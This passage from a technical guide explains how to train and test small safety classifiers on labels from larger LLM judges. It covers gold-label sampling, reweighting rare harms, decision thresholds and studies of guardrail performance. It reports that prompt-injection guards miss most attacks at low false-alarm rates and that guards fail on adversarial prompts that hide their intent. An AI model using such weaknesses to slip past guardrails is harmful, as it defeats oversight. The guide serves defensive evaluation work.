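With 200 human labels, a builder can't correct many disputed examples directly. If 15% of the majority labels are wrong, reviewing 200 disputed messages would correct about 30 of the 574 errors. The labels are more useful if the builder uses them to decide how to handle the other 3,625 disputed messages.

One reasonable plan is to use 100 labels for a random sample of disputed messages, 50 for a random sample of unanimous ones and 50 for second opinions. As in the audit of agreement bands, reviewers should label each message before seeing the votes. For each disputed message, they should then record whether the dispute came from a judge's mistake, a badly written example or an unclear policy.

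If the majority label is wrong on 15 of the 100 disputed messages, the true error rate is probably between 9% and 23%. That range is below 28%, the rate at which dropping disputed messages would start to help, so the builder can keep them if the mistakes look unrelated. If most of the mistakes concern one rule, it is better to clarify that rule and run the judges again. If there are repeated complaints about missing details, it is better to rewrite the messages.

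The 50 unanimous messages are included to catch errors the judges may share. If about 8% of the unanimous labels are wrong, as in the example with 500 shared errors, a sample of 50 has only about a 1% chance of containing none of them. A precise estimate of the error rate takes far more labels. Scarinci and colleagues checked 400 and still had a margin of error of ±1.7 points. With 200, it would have been about ±2.4.

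The second opinions should go to borderline messages. In the study of argument classification, the reviewer called 46% of the disagreements borderline, so 50 second opinions should be about enough for a sample of 100. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "unsure". In the check by Scarinci and colleagues, the annotator was unsure about only six labels, but counting those as wrong would raise the sample's overall error rate from 3.0% to 4.5%. Reviewers will probably be unsure more often about disputed safety messages.

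If a policy covers a rare harm, the builder may need to label extra messages, because a random sample of 100 could contain no examples of it. The builder should either reweight those extra labels or leave them out of the overall error estimate. The gold set should also exclude any message used to revise the policy or the judges' instructions.

### One message under each option

For example, the question "I think my ex is spying on me. How do people read the messages on someone's phone without them noticing?" has the target label "harmless". Two judges agree, and the third labels it harmful because the answer could help a spy.

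| Option | What enters the training data | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Nothing | The student may learn to flag any question about reading someone's messages |
| Majority label | The question as "harmless" | The student learns the majority's reading with full force |
| Vote-share weight | The question as "harmless", with a weight of 0.67 | The same lesson, but weaker |
| Soft label | The question with a 0.33 probability of harm | The student learns to be unsure about similar questions |
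| Rewriting | "How can I tell if my ex is reading my messages?" as "harmless" | The student gets a correct but easier example |
| Third label | The question as "borderline" | The operator decides later whether to block such questions |
| Student's uncertainty | Nothing, because the judges are in doubt | The student trains on other hard examples |
| Human review | The question with the reviewer's label | The decision can apply to similar messages too |

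A reviewer would probably choose "harmless", because the rule allows general explanations of how intrusions work. The third judge's objection applies to a detailed answer, which an output guard can catch. The reviewer could therefore add to the policy that a question about how spying works is harmless if the user wants protection, but that a response with step-by-step instructions is harmful. The judges can then relabel every similar message under the new rule. The question about secretly reading a girlfriend's messages would stay harmful, so the student could train on both questions.

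## Training the small classifier and testing it on independent labels

The small classifier learns to reproduce the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones. If the large model also labels the test set, the score measures how well the classifier imitates the large model, not how often it is correct. The test set therefore needs labels from an independent source.

Suppose a teacher labels 85% of the messages in a test set correctly, and a student scores 95% against the teacher's labels. With two possible labels, the student's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on whether it disagrees with the teacher where the teacher is right or where it is wrong. A student that was always right would score only 85% on this test, while an exact copy of the teacher would score 100%. Filtering the test set by agreement doesn't solve the problem, because errors that the judges share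 pass the filter.

*BARRED*'s students scored 99% on synthetic tests and 85% on human-labelled ones. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) found a larger gap when it reordered the results of systems from a search-engine competition using a language model's relevance ratings. People judged the reordered results to be better, so the ratings were useful for building a system. But twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when the same model graded them, and only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

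Human labels can also lose their independence, because people who see a model's label first tend to accept it even when it is wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests including deliberately wrong labels among those people are shown, to find out whether they notice.

### One teacher and a range of students

In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues published a study that keeps training labels separate from test labels. Their teacher model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts from public datasets but wrote none of them. It labelled each prompt once, without an agreement filter, so the study is evidence about training and testing, not filtering. The labelling took about eight hours on a GPU with 8 GB of memory.

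Each prompt was either safe or in one of seven categories, such as self-harm, harmful advice or illicit acts. The simplest student counts words and short letter sequences. Two others, MiniLM and DistilBERT, are encoders, which process the whole text in one pass and output a separate probability for each category. The largest, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, generates its classification as text.

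The 6,361 test prompts come from public datasets, which also supplied their labels. The prompts include 1,176 standard harmful prompts, 3,000 adversarial ones and 600 harmless ones. When a prompt appeared in both the training and the test data, da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the training copy. Anyone training on synthetic data should also keep all paraphrases and translations of a message on the same side of the train-test split.

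The table gives macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, with 95% intervals in brackets. The times are medians measured on a six-core desktop processor.

| Model | Macro-F1, standard | Macro-F1, adversarial | Benign false-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (teacher) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) | Not measured |
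| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT, 66M | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) | 24 ms |
| MiniLM, 22M | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) | 8 ms |
| Word counts | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) | 1 ms |

On standard prompts, the teacher's lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter student is probably real. Their intervals overlap slightly, but a gap of 0.053 would be unusual if the models were equally good. The paper concludes that the student raises fewer false alarms than both the teacher and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. The intervals support this only for Llama Guard, which flagged 11.5% of harmless prompts. The student and teacher differ by only six prompts out of 600.

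Among the student models, the word counter did best on standard prompts and worst on harmless ones. The standard set contains only harmful prompts, so flagging too readily barely lowers a model's score there. A builder who tested only on that set would have picked the word counter and blocked a quarter of the harmless messages that look suspicious.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues consider DistilBERT the best compromise between speed and quality, but that depends on the traffic. In 10,000 messages of which 700 are harmful, DistilBERT would catch about 540 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 960 harmless ones, if its error rates stayed the same. The slower student would catch 495 and wrongly flag 356. However, the slower student's time of 128 milliseconds is for a version compressed to 8-bit numbers. Compression lowered its macro-F1 on standard prompts from 0.503 to 0.467, so it makes sense to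 test the version that will be deployed.

The study also measured how often three of the models let harmful prompts through, whatever their category. The teacher missed 26.4% of them, the 0.5-billion-parameter student 29.2% and DistilBERT 22.9%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute these rates to a deliberately difficult test and a fixed decision threshold.

Models of every size did badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of roughly 0.20 over the whole test. The paper concludes that the définition of the category caused this, since more parameters didn't help. But the students learned the category from the teacher's labels, so they would have learned any mistakes the teacher made, even with a perfect definition. The test labels might also be wrong. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues converted each benchmark's own categories into their seven and never compared the result with human judgement. Having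 people read a hundred of the missed prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

The test prompts weren't fully held out, either, because the researchers had used them to choose the teacher from several candidates. This tends to slightly inflate the chosen teacher's score on those prompts.

### Correcting the teacher, and what the corrections were worth

Some of the teacher's labels were certain to be wrong. One dataset consists of 1,711 synthetic texts containing personal information, which the teacher often failed to detect, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues added the right category to all of them. Two other datasets contain only harmful requests. When the teacher labelled one of these safe, the researchers checked the smaller Llama Guard's label, then the category suggested by the dataset, and dropped the request if neither resolved the label. This kept about 150 requests and removed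 90.

They applied the corrections while loading the data and left the stored labels unchanged, so they could train a student with or without the corrections. They could also include or leave out class reweighting, which makes errors on rare categories count for more, and 22,332 extra prompts whose licences rule out commercial use. Each row of the table comes from a single training run of a network with about 4 million parameters.

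| Training setup | Macro-F1, standard | Benign false-positive rate | F1, self-harm | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections and reweighting | 0.422 | 16.7% | 0.573 | 48.7% |
| Without corrections | 0.443 | 17.3% | 0.623 | 47.8% |
| With 22,332 extra prompts | 0.427 | 19.3% | 0.645 | 50.0% |
| Without reweighting | 0.251 | 9.0% | 0.196 | 26.0% |

Only reweighting made a large difference. The corrections changed macro-F1 by 0.021, and the extra prompts changed it by 0.005. Ordinary variation between runs may be larger than either effect, because the same kind of network scored 0.451 on the same prompts in the study's main comparison, 0.029 above the first row here.

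Correcting labels may still be useful. The corrections affected fewer than 2,000 of 75,000 prompts, and most of the test covered other topics. They matter more for an operator who cares about personal information than for the average score. The result on extra data is useful for a company that wants to sell its classifier, because leaving out the restricted datasets seems to have lowered the classifier's performance only slightly.

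### Reweighting rare classes after the filter

About 68% of the teacher's labels were "safe", and only about 1,300 prompts were labelled as self-harm. A student can get a low average loss on such data by almost never predicting self-harm. Reweighting multiplies the loss on the positive examples of a category by a weight w:

loss = −[w q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here q is the label (1 for self-harm, 0 otherwise) and p is the student's probability. The documentation of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, suggests setting the weight to the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones. With 300 negatives and 100 positives, the weight is 3, so the positives count as if there were 300 of them.

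For self-harm, this would give a weight of about 74 (96,000 divided by 1,300), and one harmless prompt mislabelled as self-harm would pull on the student as hard as 74 ordinary examples. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore took the square root and set a maximum:

w = √(negatives / positives), but at most 12

The square root of 74 is 8.6. In a corpus of this size, only a category with fewer than about 670 examples reaches the maximum of 12.

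An agreement filter can make the imbalance worse. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 candidates in the running example concern self-harm, and the judges agree on only 20% of these but 65% of the others. The filter leaves 60 self-harm examples and 6,305 others, so the weight rises from 5.7 to 10.3. The builder therefore has to calculate the weights after filtering. A higher weight can't replace the variety that the filter removed. The student trains on the same 60 messages, but each counts for more, so any wrong label among them does more damage.

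How much reweighting really taught the student is less clear than the ablation suggests. If a message has a true probability q of being about self-harm, the weighted loss is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight w of 8.6, p reaches 0.5 when q is 1 / (1 + w), or 0.104. Training with this weight and flagging at 0.5 is therefore much like training without it and flagging at 0.104. The ablation kept the threshold at 0.5, and removing the weights lowered both recall and false alarms, as raising the threshold would have. A lower threshold might have restored much of the recall that the unweighted student lost.

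Studies of medical prediction offer some support for this. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh et al., 2026) rebalanced the classes in ten clinical datasets by duplicating patient records, removing them or adding synthetic ones. None of these methods reliably improved how well the models ranked patients by risk, and all three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Weighting the loss seems to have a smaller effect. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), it changed both the ranking and the accuracy of the probabilities only slightly across five datasets. These models used tables of measurements, and a neural network reading text may gain more from giving rare examples extra weight. Still, a builder should compare weighted and unweighted students at the same false-positive rate, not at the same threshold.

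### The decision threshold is a separate choice

The agreement threshold determines which examples the student trains on, so changing it means retraining the student. The operator can change the student's decision threshold at any time after training. The agreement threshold doesn't determine the best decision threshold, so a student trained only on unanimous labels may work best with a decision threshold of 0.3 or 0.8.

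Cognetti and Krishnamachari (November 2026) clearly show the effect on users in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They used Jev to guard a small chatbot. Jev is a commercial decision model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question. They sent the chatbot 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?"

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
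|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Block at 0.50 or above | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Block at 0.765 or above | 4.6% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 let through 17 more safe prompts and about 16 more harmful ones. The better threshold depends on what the chatbot could reveal and how many of its users are innocent. "Answered" here means only that the chatbot didn't refuse. A person checked a sample of 40 of the unguarded chatbot's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

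Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more elaborate guard, which blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3 and had Jev check the chatbot's answer to anything in between. It refused 4.0% of safe prompts and answered 5.6% of harmful ones, so the single threshold of 0.765 was slightly better. Tuning all its thresholds brought the elaborate guard down to 3.9%, but that advantage disappeared on prompts not used for tuning.

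A decision threshold, like an agreement threshold, needs testing on messages that were not used to choose it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose a decision threshold using 60% of the prompts, allowing the guard to refuse at most 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining prompts, the guard refused 14% of the safe ones. Only about 100 of the remaining prompts were safe, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

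*Gate AI* (2026) chooses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that keep the false-positive rate at or below a limit, here 1%. It then calculates which threshold would meet the same limit on each data source separately. If those thresholds differ widely, a single threshold will work poorly for some sources.

The rule needs plenty of harmless messages. If a threshold flags 6 of 600 harmless messages, the measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't tune their thresholds because their development set contained only harmful prompts, so it couldn't show whether lowering a threshold caused more false alarms.

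No threshold can help if the student ranks messages badly. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested guards against prompt injection, text that tries to redirect an AI system, on 47,611 examples. At the default threshold of 0.5, the guard Jev missed 64.9% of attacks, and two small Meta classifiers missed more than 90%. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, Jev caught only 12.5% of attacks and the Meta classifiers about 1%. Dividing the classifiers' raw scores by a temperature made their probabilities more realistic but changed no decisions at 0.5, because dividing a score by a positive number never changes its sign.

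The form of the student's output also affects how finely an operator can set the threshold. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a 395-million-parameter encoder with a guard three times its size that writes out its reasoning before answering. Their average F1 scores were almost the same, at 82.9% and 82.1%, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful messages and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Nearly all of the reasoning guard's scores were close to 0 or 1, so they barely distinguished doubtful messages from clear ones.

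### When a student beats its teacher and when it copies it

A student can be more accurate than its labels if the errors in them follow no pattern. Na flipped 30% of the training labels at random, and the encoder's F1 fell only from 83.0% to 80.6%. The encoder couldn't learn a rule that predicted the flipped labels, so it mostly learned the rule behind the others. But with 20% of the labels flipped, it did only about as well as an encoder trained on a quarter of the examples with their original labels.

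*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes the condition more generally. A student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. If a teacher mislabels one password question in ten, and nothing sets those questions apart, the student would have to get similar questions wrong to copy the mistakes. A mistake that follows a simple rule, such as calling every counterfeit-money request harmful, is much easier to copy.

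Language models tend to make the second sort of mistake. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that the models' labelling errors reflect how the classes are related.

An example from chess shows both the copying and a remedy. *CHSM8* (2026) used a 31-billion-parameter model to label the playing styles in millions of games, then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on the labels. A check against each game's data card contradicted 4.7% of the teacher's labels and 4.5% of the student's. After the student was retrained on the 80% of label sets with no contradictions, its rate fell to 0.5%. The filter worked because the check didn't depend on another model's judgement. But the same check was used to measure the improvement, so mistakes it can't detect may have survived. Safety labels can rarely be checked this definitely,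 except under policies that depend on plain facts.

A student can also outperform its teacher by training on labels from another source. The student that Lee and colleagues trained for HarmAug had an average F1 of 73.6%, compared with 70.8% for its teacher, Llama Guard 3. It scored higher on ToxicChat (62.8% against 48.6%) and WildGuardMix (75.8% against 68.5%), but lower on OpenAI Moderation (72.4% against 80.6%) and HarmBench (83.3% against 85.5%). The student had also trained on WildGuardMix's own labels. The synthetic prompts had added less than a point to its average, so they can't account for most of its lead.

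When there are several categories, the teacher can provide its two most likely labels, and the student can learn to choose between them. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a student trained this way can tolerate more label errors than one trained on the teacher's first choice. This might suit a classifier that separates fraud from harmful advice. If the only labels were "harmful" and "harmless", the two candidates would be the same for every example and would give the student no information.

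A builder should train a student several times before concluding that it has beaten its teacher, because one lucky run could easily look like an improvement. Lu and Smith trained each student five times. On a dataset of political statements, the student trained on human labels gave the same answer in all five runs for 82% of the texts, but the student trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter model did so for only 30%.

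### A checklist of symptoms and likely causes

Large drops between tests are common. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on a test with different subject matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The new prompts may simply have been harder, because they hid their intent behind a plausible context. However, Granite Guardian, another guard, which scored lower on the published prompts, lost only 6.5 points.

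If the student scores lower on a human-labelled test than on a synthetic one, a useful first step is to have people relabel about 200 of the synthetic test messages. If the student's score on those messages falls sharply under the new labels, the teacher's labels are wrong and the student has copied them. If the score stays high, the labels are fine, and the synthetic messages are probably too easy or too unlike real ones.

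| Symptom | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High score on synthetic tests, low score on human-labelled ones | Copied label errors, or a student that recognises synthetic style | Relabel a sample of the synthetic test, then fix the labels or the generator |
| High validation score, low score on a new source | The new messages differ in subject, language or form | Add training and gold examples from that source |
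| The student and the teacher miss the same messages | A blind spot in the teacher, an unclear rule or wrong test labels | Have people read the misses before adding any data |
| Good F1 in testing, many false alarms in use | A mostly harmful test set, or too few harmless look-alikes in training | Measure the benign false-positive rate on real traffic |
| The student almost never predicts a rare harm | Too few examples left after filtering | Count examples by category, generate more, then try weights and a lower threshold |
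| The student ranks messages well but has a poor F1 | A badly placed decision threshold | Choose a new threshold on separate validation data |
| Moving the threshold changes almost nothing | Scores crowded near 0 and 1 | Train a student that outputs a probability directly |
| Results differ widely between runs | Inconsistent labels or too little data | Report several runs and inspect the messages whose labels change |
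| The student beats its teacher by a wide margin | Test messages in the training data, or extra labels from the test's own source | Search for duplicates and test on an unrelated gold set |
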